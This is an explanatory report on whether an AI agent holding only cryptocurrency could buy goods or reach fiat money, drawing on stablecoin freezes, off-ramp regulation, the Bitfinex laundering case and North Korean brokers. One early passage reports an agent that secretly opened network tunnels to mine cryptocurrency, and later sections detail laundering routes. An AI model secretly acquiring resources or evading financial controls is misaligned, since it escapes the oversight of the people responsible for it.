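# Spending and cashing out cryptocurrency without a bank account

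## How cryptocurrency becomes goods or money

Cryptocurrency is digital money, and its best-known kinds are bitcoin and ether. Many computers, instead of a bank, keep the record of balances, called the blockchain. To spend cryptocurrency, an owner needs a secret key, a long number that software uses to sign each payment. Fiat money is state-issued currency such as dollars or euros. Most of it is held in bank accounts, and banks open accounts only for people and companies that can prove their identity.

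An AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running code or making purchases over many steps, can easily hold a cryptocurrency key, since a key is a number that any program can store. But it has no passport, and the law treats it as neither a person nor a company. What could such an agent buy with only cryptocurrency, and when would it need fiat money, and therefore the help of an identifiable person?

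Some AI agents already hold funds. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) describe one called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send someone a $100 tip in a token but sent $450,000 worth. They also cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent under development had opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability because it can be swapped for goods and services so easily that acquiring it is nearly the same as acquiring resources. Their argument depends on how easy the swap is, which varies with who accepts the cryptocurrency and what they ask for.

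### Wallets, stablecoins and the power to freeze

A wallet is the software or device that stores the secret keys used to spend cryptocurrency. With a self-held wallet, whoever has the key controls the money, with no company involved. Users can instead let a company keep the keys and owe them a balance, much as a bank does. Creating a self-held wallet takes seconds and doesn't require a name. However, the payments are public. Anyone can read the blockchain and see which address (a string of characters that software derives from the key) paid which other address, and when. Once someone connects an address to a person, they can also see that person's past payments from it.

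Bitcoin's price swings, which makes it inconvenient for people with bills in dollars. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The two largest are USDT, from the company Tether, and USDC, from Circle. The issuer takes in dollars, creates the same number of coins, and promises to buy them back. It also controls the blockchain program that tracks the coins, and can use it to block an address. The owner of a blocked address still has the key and can see the balance, but can't move the coins.

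Issuers can use this power quickly. On 29 October 2026, somebody drained billions of dollars from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Tether froze nearly US$1.57 billion and Circle more than US$800 million, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Ari Redbord of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs said the freezes came within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody could freeze them in the same way. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) gives an estimate that $2.4 billion in those two coins might stay out of reach, out of a suspected total of $6.36 billion.

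That hour was unusually fast because the whole industry was watching the largest exchange lose money. Tether and Circle have no reason to look at an agent that pays $40 a month for a server. Still, Tether has frozen more than $7 billion across 73 countries, according to *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. In November 2026, Tether joined the analysis firm Chainalysis and the blockchain TRON in a task force that aims to freeze criminal USDT before anyone files a complaint. The task force has no verified results so far.

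In the United States, stablecoin issuers' power to freeze coins is about to become a legal duty. The GENIUS Act, the federal law on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027, along with most of the detailed rules from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). Separate rules on money laundering and sanctions are to follow. Two Treasury bodies, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which polices money laundering, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions, published a draft of these rules in April 2026 (*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program*, 2026). Under the draft, issuers would need the technology to obey lawful orders, such as seizure warrants, to seize, freeze or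 destroy coins (Orrick, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the duty to block and freeze would extend beyond the issuer's own customers to coins held by people who never dealt with the issuer.

The proposed duty to identify holders would cover fewer people than the proposed duty to be able to stop their money. In June 2026, FinCEN and the federal banking and credit union agencies proposed that issuers identify only the customers they serve directly. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the agencies had considered a "global" duty covering every holder and found it unfeasible. If both proposals become final in this form, Circle would not have to identify an agent that received USDC from someone else, but it would still have to be able to stop that agent's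 money.

### Five routes out

An off-ramp is any service or person that takes cryptocurrency and gives fiat money in return. Marino and Juels treat off-ramps as the main place where governments can still exert control, since a bitcoin payment between two self-held wallets needs no one's permission. Three kinds of off-ramp offer this exchange openly, and a payment card has a less visible one built in. A buyer who pays a seller directly in cryptocurrency doesn't need an off-ramp.

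**Exchange.** An exchange is a company that holds customers' funds and trades cryptocurrency for fiat money or other cryptocurrency. The customer sends coins to an address the exchange controls, sells them, and requests a withdrawal. The exchange then pays fiat money into a bank account, usually one in the customer's name. The exchange learns that name through an identity check called KYC ("know your customer"), and the bank already knows it. An agent on its own can't cash out this way, because it has no documents to show the exchange and no account to receive the money.

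An over-the-counter (OTC) broker buys or sells cryptocurrency by private agreement, often in large amounts. The broker takes the coins, and the broker or a partner sends the fiat money, usually by bank transfer. A licensed broker checks identity much as an exchange does. An unlicensed broker may know the client only as a name in a chat program. The client then has little protection, because one side has to deliver first and a court is unlikely to help if the other side doesn't deliver.

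A **peer-to-peer market** is a site that matches individual buyers and sellers, who settle the fiat payment between themselves. The site typically locks the coins until the seller confirms that the money has arrived. The buyer is a stranger who pays by bank transfer, payment app or cash, and who can see the name on any account that receives the money. The site has the information it requires at sign-up and the messages between the two sides. Cash avoids the need for an account, but someone has to physically collect it, which is also a drawback of cryptocurrency cash machines.

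With a crypto debit card, the customer gives coins to a card company. The company sells them, either when the customer tops up the card or at the moment of purchase, and a bank in the card network pays the shop in fiat money. The transaction looks like any other card payment to the shop. The card company and the issuing bank know who the cardholder is. Cardholders also depend on both staying in business, and many lost the use of their cards in 2018 and 2020.

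**Direct payment.** The buyer sends cryptocurrency to an address provided by the seller or someone working for the seller. The buyer receives no fiat money. The seller decides what information to ask for, such as a delivery address for a parcel or an email address for a download, and could conceivably ask for nothing when selling a single database query.

A customer who sells cryptocurrency through an exchange, a broker or a peer-to-peer trade receives fiat money and needs somewhere to keep it until they spend it. Lacking a bank account therefore matters as much as lacking a passport. A human helper can supply both the account and the passport, but the records then carry the helper's name. Paying directly in cryptocurrency avoids these problems for some purchases, though someone usually still converts the coins into dollars.

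### When the seller's side does the converting

Sellers who accept cryptocurrency still owe wages, rent and taxes in fiat money. Many therefore use a payment processor, a company that accepts payments for them and often passes the money on in fiat. Stripe, one of the largest processors, publishes enough about its system for a reader to follow a payment from start to finish.

At an ordinary web shop that uses Stripe, the buyer picks "Crypto" at checkout. Stripe redirects the buyer to its own page to choose a coin and a blockchain network and connect a wallet. According to Stripe's developer guide, *Stablecoin payments*, each transaction is limited to $10,000, and the seller receives the money in their Stripe balance in their local currency. Under Stripe's contract terms, also titled *Stablecoin Payments*, the buyer's coins go to a deposit address belonging to either Paxos Trust Company or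 Bridge, both of which handle stablecoins for other businesses. That company holds the coins, converts them and sends fiat money to a Stripe subsidiary, which credits the seller. The buyer has legally paid once the blockchain records the deposit.

In Stripe's *Machine payments*, software agents pay for each call to a web service, and the payments "settle in fiat" in the seller's balance, so the seller never has to hold stablecoins. One of the two payment methods is x402, an open standard that lets software pay for a web request, here with stablecoins rather than dollars held in a bank. The seller's server responds to a request with a price. The agent repeats the request with a payment attached, and a company called a facilitator checks the payment and completes it on the blockchain. According to Stripe's integration guide, the server then records the payment with Stripe.

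Stripe also lets agents pay by card, but only if a customer who already has a card grants the agent limited use of it. An agent without such a customer can use only the product's stablecoin payments.

Identity checks fall mainly on the seller. A business needs a Stripe account, and Stripe reviews its request to accept stablecoins before enabling them. In the developer guide, the buyer chooses a coin, connects a wallet and waits for confirmation, with no request for identity papers. The trade site Stablecoin Insider's *How to accept stablecoin payments on Stripe* notes that Stripe also screens payments for money laundering. In practice, this means comparing the paying address with addresses that investigators have tied to crime or sanctions, which can block a payment without identifying the buyer.

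The missing identity check makes this route easier to use, but two restrictions matter more. First, Stripe accepts only USDC and two smaller dollar coins, USDP and USDG. An agent holding bitcoin or ether, which no issuer can freeze, would have to swap it for one of these coins, which an issuer can freeze, before paying a Stripe seller. Second, payments are final. Stripe's terms rule out cancellation and disputes, so an agent that pays for a service it never receives depends on the seller to agree to a refund, which goes back as stablecoins to the wallet that paid. This matters because Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip suggests that agents make expensive mistakes.

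Stripe offers machine payments in stablecoins to businesses in every US state except New York, while sellers in about thirty other countries have to write to Stripe for access. The service shows that the conversion can move to the seller's side at a large, regulated processor, but not that an agent could buy the things it would most want this way or do without fiat money altogether.

### What exchanges have to ask

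FinCEN clarified in 2013 guidance that companies exchanging cryptocurrency for customers are money transmitters under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. They must register, verify customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious activity. For transfers of $3,000 or more, they must also record the sender's details and pass them along. In 2020, regulators proposed a much lower threshold for payments that cross the US border, expressly including cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN withdrew the proposal in November 2026. The existing requirements, including the $3,000 threshold, are unchanged.

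European exchanges already identify their customers under national laws that follow EU directives. When they transfer cryptocurrency for a customer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) requires them to send information about the payer and the recipient with it. A single rulebook, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), applies from 10 July 2027. Article 79 forbids crypto companies to keep anonymous accounts, or any account that helps to disguise the customer or the transactions, including through coins designed for anonymity. It also requires banks that process card payments for shops to refuse anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU, unless later technical standards exempt some as low-risk.

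Summaries of the new EU rules, such as Digital Watch's *EU introduces updated crypto anti-money laundering framework for 2027*, mention a €1,000 threshold for one-off transactions. Under Article 19, a crypto company must run the full set of checks at or above that amount, but it must still identify the customer and verify their identity for smaller one-off transactions. It must also run the full checks when a customer opens an account, whatever the amount.

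Several European Union provisions affect software, though nobody seems to have drafted them with AI agents in mind. When someone acts on a customer's behalf, the company must identify that person and verify their authority to do so. If a transaction benefits another human being, the company must identify them too. If it cannot complete these checks, it must refuse the business and consider reporting the attempt to the authorities. An AI agent acting alone therefore cannot pass the checks, and if it acts for an owner, the company must identify the owner.

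Companies must keep customer records for five years, even for customers they refuse. For those customers, the five years start on the date of the refusal.

The ban covers only accounts that a company keeps, so people can still legally own a self-held wallet without giving their name. The law focuses on transfers from these wallets to regulated companies, which require the holder to be identified.

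### A $100 purchase, five ways

Suppose an agent has USDC in a self-held wallet and wants to buy $100 worth of data from an online seller. Suppose also that a human helper lends their name or bank account for any route that requires one, since the agent couldn't use that route otherwise.

Network fees on the cheaper blockchains are fractions of a cent, according to Eco, a company that sells stablecoin services. The main cost is the intermediary's charge for converting the coins. If the intermediary keeps a share *f* of their value, the agent must convert 100 / (1 − *f*) dollars' worth to receive $100. With a hypothetical charge of 1 percent, that is $101.01, and with 5 percent it is $105.26. Exchanges and card companies set their own price lists, while brokers and peer-to-peer traders include their margin in the rate they offer.

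| Route | Cost beyond the network fee | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Trading fee, plus any charge for withdrawal | The exchange has the helper's identity papers, the sale and the bank account. The bank has the deposit and the payment to the seller. |
| OTC broker | Gap between the broker's price and the market price | The broker has the messages and the trade, and a licensed broker has identity papers too. The bank has the transfer. |
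| Peer-to-peer market | Margin in the trader's price, plus any site commission | The site has the trade and the chat. The trader has the name on the receiving account, and the bank or payment app has the transfer. |
| Card | Conversion charge, plus any card fees | The card company and its bank have the helper's identity and the shop, time and amount of each purchase. |
| Direct, through Stripe | None at checkout for the buyer; Stripe bills the seller | Stripe and its converting partner have the wallet address, the amount and the seller. The seller has the order and any contact details it asked for. |

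Stripe covers even the network fee at its hosted checkout, according to Stablecoin Insider. The broker's row is mostly hypothetical, since a dealer who works in large lots has little reason to quote a price for $100. At an exchange, the helper still has to show identity documents, even though the sum is far below the EU's €1,000 threshold.

Direct payment also allows purchases too small to be practical by other routes. Stripe's minimum machine payment is one cent in USDC and 50 cents by card. The Block's *Stripe adds x402 integration for USDC agent payments on Base* reports that CoinGecko, which sells cryptocurrency price data, charges agents one cent per request through x402.

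If the agent pays for each request separately, the blockchain will permanently show 10,000 public entries from one address, each with a time and an amount. The entries don't include a name, but one delivery address or one deposit at an exchange is enough to link them all to a person. A bank statement for the same $100 would include the helper's name, but it would stay in the bank's files until an investigator asked for it.

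## The Bitfinex theft: five years of trying to spend stolen bitcoin

In August 2016 a hacker broke into Bitfinex, an exchange based in Hong Kong, and sent 119,754 bitcoin to a wallet he controlled. The coins were worth about $71 million at the time and more than $4.5 billion by February 2022, when US agents arrested a married couple in New York. Ilya Lichtenstein, an entrepreneur, was the hacker. His wife, Heather Morgan, who ran a small marketing company and rapped as Razzlekhan, had helped him launder the coins. The couple had good reason to keep their names away from the money, and court papers show in unusual detail what they managed to do with it.

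Lichtenstein had already stolen about $200,000 from another exchange earlier in 2016, according to the prosecutors' filing that CoinDesk (2024) reported. Morgan learned of the Bitfinex hack only in 2020. In August 2023 both pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy, and Morgan also pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States (U.S. Department of Justice, *2016 Bitfinex Hack*). In November 2024 Lichtenstein received five years in prison. Morgan received 18 months the same month (Bloomberg Law, *‘Crocodile of Wall Street’ Gets 18 Months in Crypto Case*, 2024). Lichtenstein has since left prison early for home confinement, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

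Most of the stolen bitcoin stayed in the original wallet. *Statement of Facts*, an affidavit sworn by Janczewski, an investigator for the US tax agency, the IRS, put the wallet's balance at about 94,636 bitcoin at the end of January 2022. The other 25,118, or 21 percent, had left it. Starting in January 2017, Lichtenstein had sent coins through thousands of small transfers between wallets, exchanges, darknet markets and mixing services, which pool many people's coins to hide where each came from.

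But much of the 21 percent that had been moved was still cryptocurrency when the government found it. By the time of the pleas, agents had seized about $475 million more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Husband and Wife Plead Guilty to Money Laundering Conspiracy*. Kunzelman (2024), in *Man who stole and laundered roughly $1B in bitcoin is sentenced*, quotes Lichtenstein's lawyer as saying that the "vast bulk" was never spent and that the authorities had recovered over 96 percent. A defense lawyer has reason to play down the spending, but the seizures support the claim. If the lawyer's percentage refers to coins, fewer than 5,000 are missing.

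### What the money bought

The largest sums in the affidavit went through ordinary off-ramps in the couple's real names. At one exchange, their three accounts received about $2.9 million in bitcoin between March 2017 and October 2021. The couple sold nearly all of it and withdrew the dollars to their own US bank accounts. A second exchange wired more than $758,000 to the bank account of one of Lichtenstein's companies.

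This was slow. In August 2018 Morgan complained to the first exchange that she couldn't get $8,000 to her bank to pay bills, because the exchange limited her to $500 a day by one method and $15,000 a month by wire. Her husband's wallet held hundreds of millions of dollars at the time. The $2.9 million works out to roughly $52,000 a month. At that pace, the coins in the wallet, at their 2022 value, would have lasted more than 5,000 years.

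They also sold some bitcoin for cash at a cryptocurrency cash machine. They converted more of it into fiat money through accounts at Russian and Ukrainian banks, then withdrew cash from machines in the United States, according to JD Supra's *Couple Appears to Be Cooperating with DOJ*, a law firm's summary of the plea papers. On family trips to Kazakhstan and Ukraine, Lichtenstein met couriers who handed him money, which he smuggled home. Agents who searched the couple's apartment found over $40,000 in cash, cryptonewz (2022) reported, though the court documents didn't show where it came from.

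Lichtenstein also bought gold from a precious metals dealer through a payment processor, so he never had to hold dollars. He gave his home address for the delivery. Prosecutors knew of at least 70 one-ounce coins but found none in the apartment, because Morgan had buried them. Agents later dug up gold coins in California. Buying gold moved wealth off the blockchain, but shops don't take gold or bitcoin, so the couple would still have had to sell the coins before using that wealth to pay a bill.

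### Gift cards

The most ordinary purchase in the case was a $500 Walmart gift card, bought for 0.057 bitcoin on 3 May 2020. A prepaid gift card is essentially a code that one retailer accepts as payment up to a fixed sum, and some companies sell these codes for bitcoin. The buyer needs no bank account and can shop at stores that don't accept bitcoin, because the retailer receives an ordinary gift card and need not know that bitcoin was involved. The wallet behind the Walmart purchase was used to pay the same card company about 16 times, and a chart in the affidavit shows Uber, Hotels.com and PlayStation alongside Walmart.

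Gift cards for rides, hotel rooms, games and Walmart can cover a fair part of a household's spending. But each card works only with its own brand, and landlords and tax offices don't issue them. Cards also come in small amounts, so spending the coins that agents seized would have taken more than seven million $500 cards. That limit would hardly matter to someone with a budget of $500 a month. A card's code is just text, so a program can store it as easily as a person can.

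The less obvious drawback is that the card company keeps records. This one had registered with FinCEN as a financial institution, and in 2019 it had checked Lichtenstein's identity and asked where his bitcoin came from. He answered that he had invested in it and mined it since 2013, though he had told another exchange that he got his first bitcoin in 2011. The buyer of the Walmart card used an account with a Russian email address, which by itself identified nobody. But the company had also logged the buyer's IP address, which belonged to a cloud server in New York. The hosting company's records showed that an account in Lichtenstein's name was renting the server. All but one of the 16 or so purchases came from it.

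Walmart had records of how the card was spent. Somebody used parts of its balance in three orders through Walmart's iPhone app, under Morgan's name and with one of her email addresses, for delivery to the couple's home. Three companies therefore each had records of part of a $500 purchase, and either the server or the delivery would have been enough to lead investigators to the apartment. Paying with a gift card had added one more company that kept records. The couple were exposed by receiving goods and by the connection they used to order the card, even though they never held any dollars in the process.

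### How investigators put names to the wallets

The clearest link between Lichtenstein and the stolen bitcoin was an exchange account he had opened in January 2015, a year and a half before the theft, and verified with his California driver's license and a photograph of himself. In February 2017 the account received coins that agents could trace back to Bitfinex, and it was also used to buy gold.

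Login records and transfers also linked the accounts. At the exchange that handled the $2.9 million, his account and both of Morgan's had logins from the same internet addresses in New York. Much of the bitcoin in the couple's accounts came from two accounts at another exchange, both in the names of Russian nationals. Morgan had sent her exchange her company's incorporation papers and said that its customers sometimes paid in cryptocurrency. Janczewski found only one apparent customer that had done so, a Hong Kong company with no website and no visible business.

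Accounts under other people's names kept the couple's names out of the exchanges' records for a while, but the couple lost access to some of the money when exchanges asked for documents. In early 2017 one exchange asked the holders of seven such accounts for more identification. Nobody replied, and it froze the accounts, which held over $186,000. The exchange with the two Russian-named accounts asked one holder for a bank or investment statement, got no answer, and froze about $155,000.

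Agents searched Lichtenstein's cloud storage last. In 2021 they used a search warrant to copy the files linked to one of his email accounts, many of them encrypted, and on 31 January 2022 they decrypted several. One listed 2,000 bitcoin addresses and their secret keys, which the agents used to move the 94,636 bitcoin themselves. Another was a spreadsheet of logins for exchange accounts, including six of the accounts at the first exchange, each marked "FROZEN". CyberScoop reported that Judge Beryl Howell called the keys a "smoking gun" at a detention hearing.

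Investigators traced the money only partly through the blockchain, although Assistant Attorney General Kenneth Polite said when the arrests were announced that the government had shown "we can follow money through the blockchain" (IRS, *Two arrested for alleged conspiracy to launder $4.5 billion in stolen cryptocurrency*). The two Russian-named accounts had received their money in Monero, a cryptocurrency built to hide who pays whom, and the source of that Monero was unknown. DSHR's Blog (2022), retracing the affidavit, pointed out that the Bitfinex wallet was the likely source because the funds went on to Lichtenstein's own accounts. Company files provided the names and, in this case, also a connection that was missing from the blockchain trail.

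### What a 2013 study had predicted

Three years before the theft, *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013) showed why a bitcoin thief would have trouble spending the coins. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and other computer scientists wanted to know who was behind the addresses on the bitcoin blockchain. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet companies, mining pools, gambling sites and shops, and bought things such as silver quarters, coffee and a used CD. Since they knew their own address in each payment, they could see which address belonged to the other party and label it. They also tried mixing services. One stole their money, and another twice sent them back their own coins, possibly because it had no other customers.

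They labeled 1,070 of about 12 million addresses by shopping. To label more, they used two rules to work out which addresses had the same owner.

- If one payment draws on several addresses, one owner controls them all, because signing it takes the secret key of each. The rule also chains: if A and B pay together, and later B and C do, all three belong together.
- Change goes back to the payer. Coins that arrive in one payment can only be spent whole, like a banknote, so an owner who has 10 bitcoin and pays 3 sends the other 7 back to themselves, often at a brand-new address. If exactly one receiving address had never appeared before, the researchers took it to be the change. They left out newly mined coins and payments whose change returned to an address that had just paid.

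The first rule is fairly safe, but the second is a guess about habits. A one-time change address shouldn't receive money again, yet 13 percent of those the researchers first labeled did. Much of this came from a dice game that paid winnings to the address that had placed the bet. The researchers cut the rate to 0.17 percent by allowing for the game and waiting a week before labeling an address. Even then, the rule merged Mt. Gox, a major exchange, with the drug market Silk Road and several others into one supposed owner with 1.6 million addresses, until the researchers excluded more of the ambiguous cases. Their final labels covered over 1.8 million addresses.

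The researchers also followed stolen bitcoin, and in six of the seven thefts they could study on the blockchain, some of it reached an exchange they could name. Whoever stole 3,171 bitcoin from the gambling site Betcoin in April 2012 left them untouched for eleven months, then sent more than 374 of them to exchanges by a path that was easy to follow. Tracing one deposit to an exchange is enough, because an agency that can demand the exchange's records can ask whose account received it. The researchers thought a thief with thousands of bitcoin would eventually have to use an exchange, since neither mixing services nor peer-to-peer markets handled enough money. The thief they had the most trouble following had left 2,857 of 3,257 bitcoin untouched.

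This has held up very well on the central point. Lichtenstein had far more money than most of those thieves and went to greater lengths, but he still sold through exchanges that knew his name. Janczewski's affidavit also relies on "clusters" of addresses that investigators believe share a wallet, though it doesn't give the rules for grouping them.

The claim that nothing else was big enough has held up less well. Bitcoin Fog, one of the mixing services Lichtenstein used, laundered about $400 million worth of bitcoin over its lifetime, according to Willkie's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced to twelve years in prison for money laundering* (2024), and North Korea has cashed out large sums through private brokers. But Meiklejohn and colleagues limited their claim to large sums and to bitcoin as it stood in 2013, and they conceded that a thief could deliberately defeat their second rule. They didn't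 claim that small purchases lead to an exchange, and their own purchase of coffee didn't, although it required a delivery address.

### Was spending hard, or were the thieves careless?

The key file is the best evidence that the couple were careless. Bitcoin has no issuer that could have frozen the coins, so agents needed the keys to seize them, and Lichtenstein had stored a copy with a US company that had to obey a warrant. In November 2021, a financial institution accidentally told the couple that it had given his records to investigators, according to JD Supra. They deleted data and threw a device down a garbage chute, but left the coins in the same wallet for two more months. Using bitcoin did not require any of these mistakes, nor did it require Lichtenstein to order gift cards through a server rented in his own name.

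But the agents needed evidence to get a warrant for the cloud storage, and they had the warrant before they could read the key file. They must already have connected Lichtenstein to the stolen money by other means, presumably the exchange and email records. It is harder to call those records mistakes, because a bank pays out to an account with a holder and gold has to be delivered somewhere. JD Supra argues that cryptocurrency must be converted to traditional currency before it can buy real-world items, and that this means giving an institution information that investigators can later demand. The claim about conversion is too strong, since the couple bought gold and gift cards without holding dollars, but they still gave institutions information that investigators could demand.

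The large unspent balance is only weak evidence that spending was hard. Bitcoin's price rose about sixtyfold between the theft and the arrests, so a thief who did nothing got much richer than one who cashed out early. Lichtenstein may have held the coins as much by choice as because he had trouble spending them. The frozen accounts are stronger evidence, because somebody gave up about $341,000 rather than tell two exchanges who they were and where the money came from.

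Carelessness cost the couple the fortune, but it was probably spending and cashing out that led investigators to them.

The size of the theft matters too. Three federal agencies worked on the case for years, and Bitfinex offered up to 5 percent of any recovered property as a reward. If the same $500 card had been bought with money that nobody was looking for, the card company and Walmart would have kept the same records, but probably nobody would have asked to see them.

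## North Korea's over-the-counter brokers

The Bitfinex couple had bank accounts and still struggled to move $8,000 out of an exchange. North Korea steals far more, and sanctions keep most of the world's banks from dealing with it. Its hackers stole $2.837 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025, according to a report by UN member states cited in The Daily Hodl's *North Korea Steals $2,837,000,000 in Bitcoin and Crypto in 21 Months* (2025). The FBI has since also blamed North Korea for the October 2026 theft from Binance, according to Reddy's *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist* (2026).

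North Korea pays over-the-counter (OTC) brokers, many of them in China, to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. US indictments and sanctions notices name several of these brokers. These documents contain accusations, not court findings, but they give account totals and numbers of trades that are hard to find elsewhere.

### How a broker trade works

A client tells the broker how many coins they want to sell, and the broker quotes one price for the whole lot. The quote is usually good for only a few minutes because the market moves. Selling a large lot on an exchange pushes the price down. The broker takes on that risk and charges for it by quoting below the market price.

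If the client accepts, the trade requires two payments in unconnected systems. The coins arrive within minutes, while the bank transfer may take seconds or days, and the bank can hold it or ask questions. Since one side has to pay first, people who can't go to court split the trade into small parts, deal only with partners they already know, or pay a third person to hold the coins until the bank transfer arrives.

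A broker can get fiat money by selling the coins on an exchange and withdrawing the proceeds to a bank. The broker may also have other clients who want to buy coins. China, for example, lets each person change only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency a year, so some people there will pay yuan for coins they can take abroad. The broker can pass the coins to the buyer and have the yuan sent to the seller. No money crosses a border, and the bank sees a transfer between two Chinese accounts.

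Coins from a known theft should fetch less than clean ones, because the broker may be unable to resell them. Suppose the broker buys the coins at a discount *d* to the market price and thinks there is a probability *p* that someone will freeze them before resale. For every dollar of coins, the broker pays 1 − *d* and gets back 1 − *p* on average, so the trade loses money unless *d* is at least *p*. With a 10 percent chance of a freeze, the broker should pay no more than $90 for $100 of coins, and less after allowing for costs, profit and the risk of prison. Police can raise *p* without catching anybody by warning exchanges and issuers which wallets to look for. Reddy reported that the FBI published hundreds of wallet addresses after the Binance theft.

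A broker can also avoid this risk by paying the client only after reselling the coins. The discount can then be smaller, but the client has to hand over the coins first and trust the broker to pay.

### Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong

In 2020 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with laundering money and running an unlicensed money transmitting business. They traded on two exchanges under the usernames "snowsjohn" and "khaleesi". According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), they carried out about $100.8 million in cryptocurrency transactions between July 2018 and April 2019, mostly with coins from a single exchange theft. They converted the coins into fiat money and sent it to customers for a fee.

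The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group* connects the coins to Lazarus Group, hackers under North Korea's main intelligence agency. Treasury says an employee of the exchange downloaded malware from an email in April 2018, and the hackers used it to get the private keys to about $250 million. The indictment dates the theft to late 2018, which is hard to reconcile with trades that began in July. Accounts under North Korean control then sent Tian and Li about $91 million from this theft and $9.5 million from another.

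The two men did much of their business through ordinary banks. Tian linked an account at China Guangfa Bank to his exchange account less than a week after the theft, and the exchange paid about $34.5 million in yuan into it in 491 deposits averaging roughly $70,000. Li linked accounts at nine Chinese banks, and those accounts received about $32.8 million in some 2,000 deposits averaging about $16,000. These deposits total two thirds of the $100.8 million.

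North Korea's hackers could open exchange accounts without such help. They used doctored photographs and false documents to pass identity checks at several exchanges, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency*. But passing those checks only let them trade on the exchanges. To withdraw yuan, they also needed bank accounts that would accept the money and stay open through hundreds of deposits over many months. Tian and Li had such accounts, and access to them was presumably what North Korea was paying for.

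Tian also sold about $1.45 million worth of bitcoin, 1.4 percent of the total, for Apple iTunes gift cards on a US exchange. This was laborious, taking 8,823 transactions that averaged $164 each. The Bitfinex couple had bought gift cards to shop with, but Tian could have traded his for more bitcoin, since Treasury pointed out that some exchanges accept iTunes cards as payment. The new bitcoin would have had no blockchain trail back to the theft.

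The indictment names the brokers, their usernames and their banks, but not the hackers. Tracing the coins leads to the person who sold them and received the yuan, who in this case was working for a fee. North Korea still lost some money, because the US government seized part of what was held in the accounts and addresses that the two men and others had used. It then filed a claim against 113 of these accounts and addresses.

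### Buying goods without receiving the money

A government can buy tobacco without holding yuan in its own account if someone else pays the seller. The case against Sim Hyon Sop, which prosecutors made public in April 2023, shows brokers making such payments.

Sim represented North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, and Treasury said he was in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged*, hackers sent part of their stolen coins to a bitcoin address that Sim and his brokers used to fund purchases. Sim gave payment orders to a broker whom prosecutors know only by an online username and call Chen. Chen recruited Wu Huihui in mainland China and Cheng Hung Man in Hong Kong to find front companies and arrange the payments. A front company exists to make someone else's deals look like its own. The front companies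 in Hong Kong then paid for the goods in US dollars.

According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity*, Wu converted millions of dollars' worth of stolen cryptocurrency into fiat money in 2021. Cheng worked with him to pay companies in exchange for cryptocurrency, and used front companies to get past banks' customer checks. The goods included tobacco and communications devices.

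For Sim, this was close to paying the seller in cryptocurrency. He gave up coins, North Korea got tobacco, and he never had to hold dollars. The seller received an ordinary bank transfer from a Hong Kong company and didn't need to know about the coins. The method works with any seller that has a bank account, a much larger group than those that accept bitcoin, but it depends completely on banks. In a separate case about leaf tobacco for North Korean state cigarette makers, *United States v. Sim Hyon-Sop, et al*, the US Department of Justice alleges that front companies and false papers led US banks to process at least 310 transactions, worth about $74 million, that they would otherwise have stopped or looked into.

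Besides stolen coins, Sim received cryptocurrency earned by North Korean IT workers. North Korea sends thousands of these workers to take remote jobs under false identities, and many ask for their pay in cryptocurrency. Treasury believes Sim had received tens of millions of dollars in virtual currency since September 2021, part of it from these workers. Nobody had reported the workers' coins stolen when employers paid them, so a broker would have had less reason to demand a discount.

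The brokers seem to have been replaceable. Treasury later sanctioned Lu Huaying and Zhang Jian, two more people who worked under Sim, along with Green Alpine Trading, a United Arab Emirates company they used, according to CoinChapter's *U.S. Treasury Targets Corrupt North Korea Crypto Laundering Network*. Sim's position would have been harder to fill. In a similar job, Ho Yong Chol, one of the North Korean bankers in China and Russia described in another US Treasury notice, managed transactions worth over $85 million for a single group linked to the government. North Korea keeps such bankers abroad, near the brokers and the banks, and has done so for purposes unrelated to cryptocurrency.

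### Where the Bybit money went

On 21 February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from the exchange Bybit, and within a week the FBI blamed North Korea. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* puts North Korea's thefts for all of 2024 at about $800 million. The Bybit theft accounts for just over half of the $2.837 billion in North Korean thefts that UN member states counted over 21 months.

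Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, gave the most detailed public breakdown of the stolen money in April 2025, two months after the theft. He said about 69 percent was still traceable, 28 percent had "gone dark" and just under 4 percent was frozen. The hackers had converted most of the ether into bitcoin. According to COIN360, blockchain security firms later estimated that more than $1 billion had been laundered through services that swap coins on one blockchain for coins on another.

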